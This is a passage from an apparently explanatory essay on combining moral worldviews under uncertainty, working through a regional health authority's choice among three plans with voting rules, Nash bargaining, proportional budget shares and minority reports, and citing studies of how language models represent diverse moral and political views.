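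This protects the result from meaningless answers. When Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random, a plain average agreed with the fake model more than with any real one. Their own method was hardly affected.

The retraining is more troubling. Llama2-13B, an older open model, agreed least with the consensus on deontology and utilitarianism. The researchers changed only how it represents the names of those two theories. Its agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 37.7 to 59.0 on deontology and from 41.6 to 49.8 on utilitarianism. With a fifth model in the group, the gains were only about 6 points each. In a group of four Llama models that agreed poorly with one another, the retrained model moved slightly further from the consensus.

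Yuan and colleagues say they are looking for coherence, not moral truth, and they take the failure among the Llama models as a sign that the method doesn't invent a consensus where none exists. That is fair, but the method treats a model that disagrees with the rest the same way whether it has misunderstood deontology or understood it better than they did. GPT-4o mini may also have influenced the consensus. It agreed with the consensus most on four of the five headings, and it wrote the summaries of the dilemmas that all the other models judged.

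The authority could reasonably use the first half of this method within a row, where the models all answer the same question, and ask adherents to look at any model that disagrees. It should never use the method across rows. The utilitarian scores are far from those of the other three worldviews, so the method could wrongly flag the utilitarian models as unreliable judges of some shared answer. Retraining them to agree could leave all four rows putting plan A last, with no row representing the utilitarian view.

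### Choosing a rule is a moral choice

Some designers of AI systems hope to avoid moral theory by combining people's preferences. Baum and Slavkovik reply that this still requires moral decisions about who has a say, how to measure what they want and which rule combines the answers.

They illustrate the last of these with a content moderation system that must decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked, injured child during the Vietnam War. Removing the post counts as good for protecting children, bad for preserving history and neutral for access to public material. Leaving it up counts as bad for the first and good for the other two. If an option needs two good marks to be permissible, the system must leave the post up. If a single bad mark rules an option out, neither option is permissible, even though the facts and marks are the same.

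Baum and Slavkovik cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no rule for combining rankings can meet three attractive conditions at once: an option that everyone prefers should win, no single voter should always decide, and the order of two options shouldn't depend on a third. My Favourite Theory fails the second condition by design. The Borda count fails the third, which is why the extra clinic plan moved B above C. Pairwise voting meets both of these conditions but sometimes produces a cycle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X.

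They also discuss the economist Amartya Sen's condition that some matters belong to particular people and shouldn't be decided by a collective rule. The remote community might accept that the whole region decides whether to pay for a clinic, but not that the city's residents vote on which languages the clinic's nurses speak.

The choice of rule should depend on what the weights mean. If they are the director's credences, and she has some idea of how the stakes compare, a weighted sum makes the fullest use of her beliefs. If they represent the residents, a pairwise vote is easier to defend, because nobody gains influence by claiming higher stakes. In the health case, both rules lead to plan C, as do the Borda count and the rescaled sum. But C's position is less secure than this agreement suggests, because it beats the clinic by only 0.55 to 0.45 and depends on the utilitarian worldview's second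 preference. The authority should publish its rule before it collects any scores, because a director who chose the rule afterwards could make a respectable case for whichever of the three plans she already wanted.

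## Bargaining and giving each worldview a share

A worldview with 0.40 of the weight can lose every vote and every weighted sum. Bargaining rules give it something to trade, and proportional rules give it control of a share of the money or the decisions.

### The moral parliament

The idea of letting moral theories bargain became public in a blog post by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), he describes an imaginary parliament, which he was developing with Toby Ord. Each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support and vote, and the uncertain person does what the parliament decides. (The Moral Parliament Tool takes its name from this idea.)

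In Bostrom's parliament, the delegates mistakenly believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes always wins. Without this belief, a bloc with 51 per cent of the votes would have no reason to bargain with the others. Always choosing the option with the most votes avoids the risk that a lottery would pick something almost every delegate opposes. In Bostrom's example, a person who is 90 per cent confident in egoism and 10 per cent confident in utilitarianism might donate some of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

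Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop the proposal in more detail and apply it to a choice of dinner. Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She has 40 per cent credence that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent that the welfare of animals such as pigs matters but that of clams doesn't, 10 per cent that the welfare of all animals matters, and 20 per cent in a strict rule against eating pork. The theory she finds most likely recommends the pie, which she enjoys most. The linguine is most likely to be permissible, at 50 per cent. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it and several strongly object to each of the others.

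In the health case, a parliament of 100 would have 40 utilitarian delegates, 25 egalitarian, 20 rights-based and 15 care-based. If all the delegates voted for their favourite plan, plan A would have a 40 per cent chance of being chosen, B 45 per cent and C 15 per cent. They can do better with a deal in which 90 delegates vote for C and the other 10, all rights-based, still vote for B. The table gives each worldview's expected score.

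| | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Rights-based | Care-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 49 | 59.5 | 52.5 | 42 |
| Deal: 90% chance of C, 10% of B | 54 | 73 | 55 | 96 |
| Plan C for certain | 60 | 70 | 50 | 100 |

All four worldviews would gain from the deal, but the parliament then counts the votes and adopts C for certain. This leaves the rights-based worldview with 50, less than it expected with no deal at all. Its delegates gave up votes for a chance of getting the clinic, when they had no such chance. This may not matter when one person is imagining the parliament, because Newberry and Ord can stipulate that the delegates don't know about the trick. They concede that real delegates would find out over time. If the rights-based delegates were people from the remote community, the authority would have to hold the lottery it had promised.

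### The weighted Nash solution

Knowing that the delegates bargain isn't enough for the authority to work out which deal they would reach. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) use the Nash bargaining solution from economics, in a version that allows unequal weights.

It starts from a fallback (economists call it the disagreement point), which is what each worldview gets if the talks fail. If worldview i has weight wᵢ, gives an option the score uᵢ and would get dᵢ from the fallback, the rule picks the option that maximises

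(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^wₙ

and it considers only options that leave no worldview below its fallback. Options include lotteries between plans, scored by their averages.

Suppose failure to agree leaves every worldview at zero. Plan A gains nothing for the rights-based and care-based worldviews, and Plan B gains nothing for the utilitarian one, so both plans have a product of zero. Plan C wins with a product of 60^0.40 × 70^0.25 × 50^0.20 × 100^0.15, or about 64.9.

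A lottery between A and B has a positive product, because every worldview then has some chance of a good score. With a 40 per cent chance of A, the product is about 48, still well below C's. Adding a small chance of A or B to C doesn't raise the product either. The test is to divide each worldview's score for the other plan by its score for C, multiply by its weight and add up the results. A small chance of the other plan raises the product only if the total is above 1, and the totals are 0.70 for A and 0.85 for B. Since the logarithm of the product is concave, a larger chance can't raise it if a small one doesn't.

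The formula is immune to two of the tricks that worked against earlier rules. Multiplying all the utilitarian scores by 100 multiplies every product by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change and the utilitarian delegate gains nothing by claiming higher stakes. Splitting utilitarianism into three identical theories, as the consultant did to defeat the clinic, also changes nothing, because raising a number to the power 0.40 gives the same result as raising it to three smaller powers that add up to 0.40 and multiplying the results.

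### How the fallback can decide the result

Now suppose the authority has already signed a contract for plan A, which goes ahead unless all the delegates agree on something else. The fallback scores are 100, 10, 0 and 0. No alternative can give the utilitarian delegate more than 100, so it rejects every offer and plan A goes ahead. This would happen even if the utilitarian weight were 0.01. Here, a procedure that requires everyone's consent produces value collapse.

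If the treaty makes B or C the default, that plan also stays, because each of the three is some worldview's favourite. An official who wanted screening could therefore make it the default by signing the contract first, and it would stay even if everyone then negotiated in good faith.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that bargaining between theories is a metaphor, so there is no fact about what would happen if the talks failed, and somebody has to choose a fallback. The candidates they consider include giving each worldview the lowest score it could get from any available option, holding a lottery weighted by credence to decide which worldview will choose, and using an outside default, such as doing nothing.

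| Fallback | Result in the health case |
|---|---|
| Each worldview gets its worst score | Plan C |
| A weighted lottery decides who chooses | About a 90% chance of C and 10% of B |
| Plan A goes ahead | Plan A |
| Plan B goes ahead | Plan B |

The second row shows the parliament's deal. The rights-based delegate expects 52.5 from the lottery but would get only 50 from C, so it insists on a small chance of the full clinic.

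Even with the worst-score fallback, adding a bad option can change which plan wins. If the list includes the earlier plan to close the city's main hospital, the utilitarian delegate has so much to lose if bargaining fails that the differences between A, B and C hardly affect its bargaining, and B wins. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest setting the fallback from undominated options only. This excludes the hospital plan, which plan A dominates, so C wins again.

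A worldview with very little weight can also win because it would lose so little if talks failed. Suppose a worldview with weight 0.99 scores option X at 100 and option Y at 90, while one with weight 0.01 scores them at 0 and 100. If failed talks would leave the first at −1,000 and the second at 0, the formula picks Y outright, because the ten points the first would give up are few compared with what it would lose without an agreement. If the fallback is instead each worldview's worst score, Y gets only a 1 per cent chance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that Nash bargaining resists fanaticism somewhat better than a weighted sum but isn't immune to it.

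They are more troubled by what they call the problem of small worlds. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help local homeless people. She splits her credence equally between a utilitarian theory and a common-sense theory. Under the utilitarian theory, killing the one is slightly better than letting two die, and reducing extinction risk is much better than helping the homeless. Under the common-sense theory, killing the one is much worse than letting two die, and helping the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk.

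If Jenny treats these as two separate bargains, she should toss a fair coin for each, which gives her a 50 per cent chance of killing someone. On Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's numbers, both theories then score an average of 0. If she treats them as one bargain, she follows each theory on the issue where it has more at stake. She lets the two die and funds the work on extinction risk, and both theories score 9 out of a possible 10. But nobody can bargain over all of life's decisions at once, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer at least one version of the weighted sum.

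### Dividing the money

If a decision concerns money, the authority could divide the budget instead of searching for a single plan. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from the case of Jane, who is giving away her fortune. She is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They think that if her credences in the two theories are 60 and 40 per cent, she should split the money 60–40.

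A weighted sum rarely recommends such a split. Suppose that, under each theory, a dollar is worth five times as much when it goes to that theory's own charity. Giving everything to deworming then has an expected value of 340 on Kaczmarek and colleagues' figures, compared with 308 for the 60–40 split. They reply that the calculation assumes a common scale, which may not exist. They also find seeking the best compromise between moral theories more attractive than seeking the best gamble.

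Under Moral Marketplace Theory, each worldview owns its share of the budget and can spend it as it likes. This is also the fallback if the worldviews don't agree on a trade, so the theory answers the question Greaves and Cotton-Barratt left open about which fallback to use. Worldviews trade only when the trade benefits everyone who takes part in it.

Some trades are obviously worthwhile. In another case, Jane splits her credence equally between a theory that favors more births and one that favors fewer. If each theory's half of the money went to its preferred cause, fertility treatment for one and contraception for the other, the effects would cancel out and the result would score 0 on both theories. Bed nets against malaria have some value on both, so the trade is to spend everything on those, which scores 3 on each. Spending all the money on one theory's preferred cause would have scored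 10 on that theory.

A compromise has to be much better to be worth making when the worldviews' favourite projects don't cancel each other out. If two worldviews have equal shares of the budget and neither values the other's project, each already gets half the value it would get from the full budget. Rethink Priorities therefore suggests that a shared project needs to be at least half as good as each worldview's favourite. It expects few such compromises between worldviews that prioritise very different groups. Worldviews could also make loans, if one favours spending now and another later, or bets, in which one pays another if the world turns out a certain way.

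A worldview's share can include time as well as money. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, considers Kathleen, who is planning both her career and her donations. According to one of her moral theories, she should do climate research, and according to the other, she should give to global health charities. Each theory has a share of her working hours and her wealth. The climate theory's money can be exchanged for some of the health theory's hours, so Kathleen spends more of her career on research and gives all her donations to health.

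Lloyd also argues that the Nash formula penalises caution. Suppose a theory with 60 per cent credence ranks a certain sum above a gamble with the same average, while its rival is risk-neutral. If the fallback is a lottery over who controls the whole budget, bargaining leaves the cautious theory with only about half of the money, because it ranks even a bad deal above the lottery. Lloyd sees no reason why a moral theory's attitude to risk should reduce its share by a sixth. Giving each theory its own money as the fallback removes both the lottery and this penalty.

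Suppose the health authority has $10 million and may divide it among the delegates. The utilitarian delegate gets $4 million and spends it on screening. The egalitarian and rights-based delegates want the clinic, which costs $6 million, but have only $4.5 million between them. They need the care-based delegate's $1.5 million and have a good chance of getting it, because some screening in the city and a clinic in the remote community would leave neither group abandoned. If the care-based delegate agrees, the money funds a full clinic and a smaller screening programme, a combination none of the original plans offered.

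### When a decision can't be divided

If the clinic cost $8 million, those three delegates could pay for only three-quarters of it, and a partly built clinic may treat nobody. They would have to get the other $2 million from the utilitarian delegate, who might not want anything they could offer in return.

Other decisions can't be divided. Kaczmarek and colleagues use a version of the trolley problem in which the only way to save two strangers is to push George in front of the trolley. Someone with 10 per cent credence in a theory that requires pushing him can't give that theory a 10 per cent share of the decision. Dividing the effort may also be worse than either alternative. In another of their cases, 10 giraffes and 20 canaries are trapped in two flooding mineshafts. Using all the available bricks to block one shaft saves every animal in it, and blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12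 canaries. Splitting the bricks between the shafts kills all the animals.

For choices between separate options, Lloyd proposes giving each theory a fair chance in a lottery and letting it trade that chance. If only A and B were available, the utilitarian worldview would start with a 40 per cent chance of getting plan A.

A 40 per cent chance of the whole budget doesn't feel much like a guaranteed 40 per cent of it, but the Nash formula rates the two equally if, under each theory, the value of money is proportional to the amount. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a drawback, because they doubt that people who want to split a donation would be just as happy to let a weighted coin decide where all of it goes.

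### Ten similar decisions

Giving each worldview a fair share is easier when similar decisions recur. Suppose the authority faces ten of them, one a year, and each offers only A or B with the original scores. Under a weighted majority, B wins by 0.60 to 0.40 every year. Under a proportional rule, A wins four times and B wins six times.

| Average score over ten decisions | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Rights-based | Care-based |
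|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted majority: B ten times | 0 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Proportional rule: A four times, B six | 40 | 64 | 60 | 36 |

Under the majority rule, the utilitarian worldview has no influence in ten years, although it has more weight than any other. Bostrom's parliament wouldn't help if it took each decision separately, since there is no plan C to offer as a compromise and B would get the most votes every time. Nash bargaining would help if the authority used the worst-score fallback. The three worldviews that prefer B then count as a single delegate with 0.60 of the weight, and the formula gives A exactly 40 per cent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove this result for two theories and two options.

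The authority can carry this out without a lottery by keeping a running score for each plan's supporters. Every year it adds 0.40 to A's score and 0.60 to B's, funds the plan with the higher score, and subtracts 1 from that score. B wins the first year, which leaves A with 0.40 and B with −0.40. The next year the scores rise to 0.80 and 0.20, so A wins. The full sequence is B, A, B, A, B, which then repeats. Social choice theorists study rules that carry past losses forward in this way under the name "perpetual voting".

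A fixed rota misses an opportunity when the stakes vary. Suppose the utilitarian score for screening rises to 100 in four epidemic years and is 40 in the other six. If A's four wins fall in the epidemic years, the utilitarian average is 40. If they are spread evenly over good and bad years, the average is about 26, with no gain for the other worldviews. Newberry and Ord's delegates would find this improvement themselves, because they can trade votes on minor decisions for support on the ones they consider important.

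### Objections to sharing influence

The most obvious complaint is that the policy is inconsistent. The authority would keep its treaty in six years out of ten and break it in the other four, and the remote community might reasonably call that a broken treaty. If so, the rights-based average of 60 is much too high. Defenders can answer that the policy is consistent in the share it gives each worldview, like a coalition government whose parties take turns getting what they want. That answer works for separate projects, such as ten clinics in ten communities, but not for one clinic that opens and closes, which the authority should treat as a single decision.

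Newberry and Ord admit a related weakness in their parliament. If it makes decisions one at a time, it can end up with a sequence that every theory considers worse than another available sequence. Making all the decisions together solves this, but is too complicated to be of much practical use. The authority could at least plan the ten years together.

Delegates may also exaggerate. Suppose the rights-based adherents falsely score C at 0 under the Nash formula with a fallback of zero. Every plan then has a product of zero, and the best lottery gives about a 57 per cent chance of C, 36 per cent of B and 7 per cent of A. By their true scores, the adherents get an average of about 64, up from 50. As with tactical voting, this matters for groups of residents but not for a single uncertain person. Fixed shares are less vulnerable to exaggeration, since adherents who call every year an epidemic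 year still win only four times in ten.

Fixed shares don't prevent threats, however. A delegate could threaten to spend its money on a campaign against the clinic unless the others pay it to stop. Rethink Priorities asks whether a bargaining model should allow such extortion and, if not, how to prohibit it formally. Before the talks begin, the authority could write down how each delegate would spend its share if the others couldn't see what it did, and use that as the fallback.

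Proportional rules also give influence to bad views. If a tenth of the residents think the health of a despised caste matters less, the rule gives them one decision in ten, whereas a majority vote would give them none. The trolley case raises the same difficulty for an individual, because a lottery gives the theory with 10 per cent credence a 10 per cent chance of having George killed, unless a bargain with the other theory prevents this. Kaczmarek and colleagues believe that nobody should push him. The authority can apply a floor or a threshold for prohibitions before it shares anything out, but the protection then comes from that step and not from the proportional rule.

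Finally, sharing gives a lower average weighted score, but it is less sensitive to how the worldviews' scores are scaled. With the original weights, ten years of plan B average 54, and the proportional sequence averages only 49.4. But if the utilitarian scores were just 1.3 times as large, plan A in all ten years would have the highest average. The policy that maximises the average would therefore switch from no screening to screening every year because of a small change in a scale that nobody knows how to set. The proportional policy would still give four years to one plan and six to the other.

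How far this justifies the loss depends on what the weights represent. If they are the director's credences, she may reasonably decide to do what is most likely to be best, since a theory isn't wronged by losing ten times in a row. If they represent residents, two-fifths of the region have paid for a health service for ten years and never got the plan they wanted, and 4.6 points seems a fairly small loss to accept to avoid that.

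## Reporting minority perspectives

A minority perspective is a worldview, or a group of worldviews, whose preferred option is not the one recommended. There will usually be some, whichever rule the health authority uses. If the authority recommends plan C, every worldview except the care-based one is a minority perspective.

### What a minority report contains

A useful minority report includes the plan that scores highest under the minority worldview, the strongest reason for preferring it in terms the worldview's holders would accept, the worldview's regret, and the change that would meet their objection. Regret is the worldview's score for its best plan minus its score for the chosen plan.

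| Regret | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Rights-based | Care-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Plan B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Plan C | 40 | 30 | 50 | 0 |

Plan C is the only plan that leaves no worldview with a regret above 50 out of 100, but the rights-based worldview still has a regret of 50. A press release that called C "acceptable to all four worldviews" would hide this.

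The rights-based regret of 50 isn't necessarily a bigger loss than the utilitarian regret of 40, since regrets, like scores, may not be comparable between worldviews. Averaging the regrets would add no information beyond the weighted sum. The top plan under each worldview here scores 100, so the weighted average regret is 100 minus the weighted score, or 33.5 for C.

The rights-based report might read like this:

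Under the rights-based worldview (weight 0.20), plan B, the full treaty clinic, is preferable to the recommended plan C. The strongest reason for this dissent is that the authority owes this community a clinic, and it may not pay half of a debt because the other half of the money would do more good elsewhere. Regret under this worldview is 50 out of 100. The authority would meet the objection by setting aside the money to finish the clinic, committing to a date, and getting the community's agreement to the delay, but not by providing more screening.

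A careless writer might have given the reason as "breaking the treaty could damage trust in the health service". That is a utilitarian reason for keeping treaties, and people who hold the rights-based worldview would say it is not the reason that matters.

The egalitarian worldview also prefers B, but it needs its own report. Its regret is 30, and its objection is that C leaves much of the health gap between the community and the city. The authority could reduce that gap by sending more of C's money to the community's sickest patients, whether or not it sets a date for finishing the clinic. A combined report on the two worldviews would probably leave out one of these remedies.

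### Finding reasons that holders would accept

A language model can write a dissent quickly, but it may give the wrong reason for it. The 2025 version of *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* compared the reasons that models and people gave for their moral judgements. The researchers took dilemmas from a Reddit forum about personal conflicts and had a model rewrite them to disguise their source. They kept 32 human judgements for each of the 1,618 dilemmas, or 51,776 in total. Each judgement included a verdict on whether the person's behaviour was acceptable and an explanation. Language models then judged each dilemma 32 times as well.

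A panel of several models matched the human judgements most closely. Its share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by 22 percentage points on average, and by 31 points on the dilemmas that most divided people. On these dilemmas, even the best models often settled on a single verdict, usually "acceptable".

The researchers also sorted the values in the explanations into 60 types. The models' ten most common values accounted for 81.6 per cent of their mentions, compared with 35.2 per cent for people's ten most common values. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's. Nine values appeared on both top-ten lists, so the models largely matched people on the most common values but rarely mentioned most of the others. The gap in variety between models and people was widest when people disagreed, which is when an authority most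 needs minority reports.

To narrow the gap, the researchers developed a method called Dynamic Moral Profiling. It counts how often people mention each value when they discuss a topic, then draws random profiles in which common values are more likely to appear. One profile might give honesty an importance of 0.5, care 0.3 and harmony 0.2. The model receives a new profile each time it judges the dilemma. The method reduced the average difference from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 where people were most divided. The ten most common values fell to 51.3 per cent of mentions. Profiles built from the six broad categories of Moral Foundations Theory produced no improvement.

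The profiles came from explanations in the same dataset, all written by users of one forum. The result therefore shows that models can use information about people's values, but not that they can infer those values themselves. The authority should first ask people who hold each worldview for their reasons. It could then use a model for the drafting to save time.

Sometimes a model won't argue for a position at all. *POW* (2025), an audit of the political views that models will defend, found that most were unwilling or unable to argue for authoritarian positions, or for positions that are liberal and economically right-wing. Most were willing to argue for more extreme versions of their own left-liberal views. Each version of Meta's Llama models defended a wider range of views than the last, so this may be improving. But if the authority's list included a libertarian worldview, someone should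 check that the model argued that worldview's dissent as well as it argued the others'.

### Covering the full range of views

Even if every report is accurate, the reports together may omit views that many residents hold. Overton pluralism is the aim of presenting the full range of reasonable answers. It is named after the "Overton window", political science's term for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.

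Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this aim into a score. They recruited 1,208 people, chosen to represent the US population, and gave each three questions from a set of 60 about politics and personal values. The participants wrote their own views, rated how well eight models' answers represented those views, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers treated people who voted alike as holding one viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if the people who held it gave its answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. Its score on a question was the fraction of viewpoints it covered.

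The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, where 1 would mean covering every viewpoint. Counting a viewpoint as covered when any of the eight models covered it raised the score to only 0.69.

These scores count every viewpoint equally. The researchers also calculated a version that weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. On gun control, for example, they found six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, held by about 61 and 5 per cent of participants, so it scored 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted. The other seven models covered none. Over all 60 questions, the average weighted score was 0.48. Representing only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52, higher than seven of the eight models. The models often failed to represent majorities as well as minorities, although the researchers suggest that ratings from large groups may just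 be more varied.

The unweighted scores probably make the models look worse than they are, because the method can divide people into very small groups. On a question about gay conversion therapy, it found 13 viewpoints. Several models covered only two of them, for a score of 0.15, but 82 per cent of participants held one of those two. The published figures imply that at least eight of the 13 viewpoints had only one supporter each. One person in a group of about 60 is hardly a significant part of the population, so a model could reasonably leave out most of those viewpoints.

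For newer models, Poole-Dayan and colleagues used another language model to predict how people would rate the answers. On the 15 political questions, Grok-4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19, compared with 0.36 for o4-mini, the best of the original eight models on those questions. The automated ratings ranked the original models in much the same order as people's ratings did, but they scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.10 too high, so small differences mean little. Developers have since released newer models.

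These averages also don't show whose views are missing. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, surveyed 70 works on pluralism and related topics and found only four on Overton pluralism that met their criteria. All four treated the population as a whole, without separate results for countries or social groups. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds that existing measures don't identify which topics the answers leave out. If the authority measured coverage across the whole region, its reports could score well while leaving out most of what the remote community thinks. It should ask members of the community separately whether the reports represent their views.

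The wording of the request can also narrow the range of perspectives a model reports. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with the separate claims people made in online discussions, and found that the models covered fewer of them when the user revealed a belief. A director who wants a model to draft the dissents therefore shouldn't tell it which plan she favours.

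### Why being mentioned isn't the same as having influence

The authority could cover every viewpoint in its report without changing which plan it funds. One way to check a worldview's influence is to remove it and recalculate the weighted sum. The totals in the table exclude points from removed worldviews. Rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1 would change the totals but not the winners.

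| Worldviews removed | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 54.0 | 66.5 | C |
| Utilitarian | 2.5 | 54.0 | 42.5 | B |
| Egalitarian | 40.0 | 29.0 | 49.0 | C |
| Rights-based | 42.5 | 34.0 | 56.5 | C |
| Care-based | 42.5 | 45.0 | 51.5 | C |
| Egalitarian and rights-based | 40.0 | 9.0 | 39.0 | A |
| Egalitarian and care-based | 40.0 | 20.0 | 34.0 | A |
| Rights-based and care-based | 42.5 | 25.0 | 41.5 | A |
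| All except utilitarian | 40.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | A |

Removing the utilitarian worldview makes B win, so that worldview affects the result even though its favourite plan doesn't win. Removing any one of the other three leaves C the winner. On their own, these results might suggest that those three worldviews have no effect and that the authority has a case of value collapse.

The three worldviews together affect the decision, even though removing any one of them changes nothing, because removing any two makes A win. Under My Favourite Theory, by contrast, the authority funds A with or without the other three worldviews, so together they have no effect.

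The authority should print this information with each dissent. The rights-based report would say that removing this worldview alone does not change the outcome, but removing it along with either the egalitarian or the care-based worldview makes A win. Residents could then see that the worldview affects the decision, but only in combination with others.

### Four powers a minority may have

Being mentioned is the weakest power a minority can have. The authority could also let a minority require a written reply, send the case to a person, or veto the plan. Each power needs a threshold, and the thresholds in this table are only examples.

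| Power | Possible threshold | Who could use it against plan C |
|---|---|---|
| Mention in the report | Any regret above 0 | Utilitarian, egalitarian, rights-based |
| Forcing a reply | Regret of at least 40 | Utilitarian, rights-based |
| Sending the case to a person | Regret of at least 50 and weight of at least 0.10 | Rights-based |
| Veto | Regret of at least 80 under worldviews that together hold 0.30 of the weight | Nobody |

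**Mention** costs almost nothing, so its threshold can be very low.

**A reply** takes staff time, but it makes the authority deal with the objection. The authority should have to answer the dissent's reason and say whether it will make the proposed change. If a dissent claims that the authority is paying only half of a debt, "We have carefully considered all views" doesn't answer it. A dissent that alleges a factual error should get a reply regardless of its regret, because such an error could affect every worldview's scores.

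**Sending the case to a person** makes most sense when software produced the recommendation, but if the director produced it, the authority could also refer the case to someone who took no part in the evaluation. If the threshold is too low, that person will see so many cases that she approves them without much thought. The minimum weight in the table reduces the number of cases, but it isn't always appropriate. If the weights measure representation, even a tiny weight can stand for thousands of residents, and a severe loss that falls mainly on them deserves a person's attention.

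The authority shouldn't rely on a model to identify difficult cases. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 345 high-stakes dilemmas, each with descriptions of people who held various values. For each dilemma, one of these people was torn equally between two values, so the correct answer to whether that person would find the action acceptable was "ambiguous". GPT-5 gave this answer 24 per cent of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet 51 per cent and the best model 63 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. A rule that refers only the cases a model labels ambiguous would therefore miss many of the hardest ones. Thresholds for regret and weight don't depend on that label, but they do depend on accurate scores.

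**A veto** can protect people from a wrong that no benefit to others should outweigh, which a weighted sum can't guarantee. But the result is very sensitive to the threshold. Suppose any single worldview could veto a plan that left it with a regret of 50 or more. Three worldviews would veto A, the utilitarian worldview would veto B, and the rights-based worldview would veto C, leaving no plan. With a threshold of 51, C would survive and win. The weights would make no difference in either case. If an existing screening contract went ahead whenever every plan was vetoed, the rights-based worldview's veto of C would lead to the plan it considers forbidden.

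A veto meant to protect a minority can also cause value collapse by letting that minority dominate. If only the rights-based worldview had a veto, as guardian of the treaty, it could reject A and C and get B every time, whether its weight was 0.20 or 0.01 and whatever the other worldviews' scores were.

Requiring a combined weight of 0.30 for a veto prevents a very small minority of worldviews from blocking everything, though in the health case the utilitarian worldview could still block B by itself. The authority could also limit the veto to matters that mainly concern the people who hold it. Or the veto could expire, so that it forces the authority to reconsider and publish its reasons but doesn't stop the plan for good.

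### When to overturn a majority

A system could go further and adopt the minority's answer instead of the majority's. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examines when this improves accuracy. Three models from different companies answered 1,754 questions in science, mathematics, common sense and similar subjects, then debated them for two rounds. They ended up split 2–1 on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of these, about one in four.

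Always following the lone dissenting model would have corrected 175 decisions and made 511 correct ones wrong. Asking GPT-4o to read the debates and choose a side corrected 70 and made 94 wrong. Both methods were worse than keeping the majority's decision. The researchers suspect that a language model used as a judge makes the same kinds of mistakes as the models it judges.

Their own system, Minority Sentinel, is a small statistical classifier trained on 22 features of the debate, including whether the lone model kept its position, how often the others endorsed its reasoning, and whether any model changed sides without a good reason. The classifier estimates the probability that the minority is right and overturns the majority only if this exceeds a threshold. For each set of questions, the researchers chose a threshold that left at least 95 per cent of correct majority decisions in place.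 The system overturned 48 decisions, 39 of them rightly and 9 wrongly, which raised accuracy by 1.71 percentage points out of a possible 10. They acknowledge that choosing thresholds on small sets of questions may have made the results look better than they would be on new questions.

All of the test questions have correct answers, so the researchers could train the classifier on cases where they knew whether the minority was right. The health authority has no such cases. Some of the classifier's features would also mean something different. A lone model that keeps its position on a mathematics problem may have detected an error that the others missed, whereas the rights-based role and the other three roles are meant to keep their positions.

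The study helps the authority more with factual disputes. If two roles say that the clinic has doctors and one insists that it doesn't, the authority should have someone phone the clinic instead of settling the matter by a vote.

### False balance and token dissent

Minority reports can create false balance, which makes a poorly supported position look as strong as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues warn that this can happen if the range of reasonable answers is badly defined. They suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, although they note that language models struggle to do this.

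The authority can print each worldview's weight at the top of its report, but a weight isn't evidence for a factual claim. If the rights-based dissent included the claim that screening kills more people than it saves, the worldview's weight of 0.20 wouldn't make that claim 20 per cent likely to be true. The authority should remove false claims from a dissent before publishing it, but leave the moral argument unchanged. It should decide whether a worldview is too abhorrent to include when it draws up the list.

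It is better to give every worldview the same half page, and show its weight and regret clearly, than to make the length of each report proportional to the worldview's weight. With proportional lengths, a worldview with a weight of 0.01 and a regret of 100 would get about one sentence, even if the plan was a disaster for the people who held it.

A bland summary that favours nobody isn't a solution either, because it can leave out minority views altogether. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models covering more viewpoints tended to seem more politically slanted to readers. The correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41, but with only seven models, it could easily be due to chance.

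Even token dissent, which an authority publishes for appearance's sake and doesn't intend to act on, could help a minority. The remote community could use it in an appeal or quote it when the next budget is due. Critics could argue that token dissent is worse than silence because it lets the authority claim that it listened. That is a good reason to give minorities more power than being mentioned, but it doesn't justify leaving out their objections.

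The authority can also make token dissent easier to detect by having each report end with a line on what the dissent changed, even if the answer is "nothing". But it shouldn't set a target for how many dissents change a plan, because staff could meet it by adding weak objections that are easy to satisfy.

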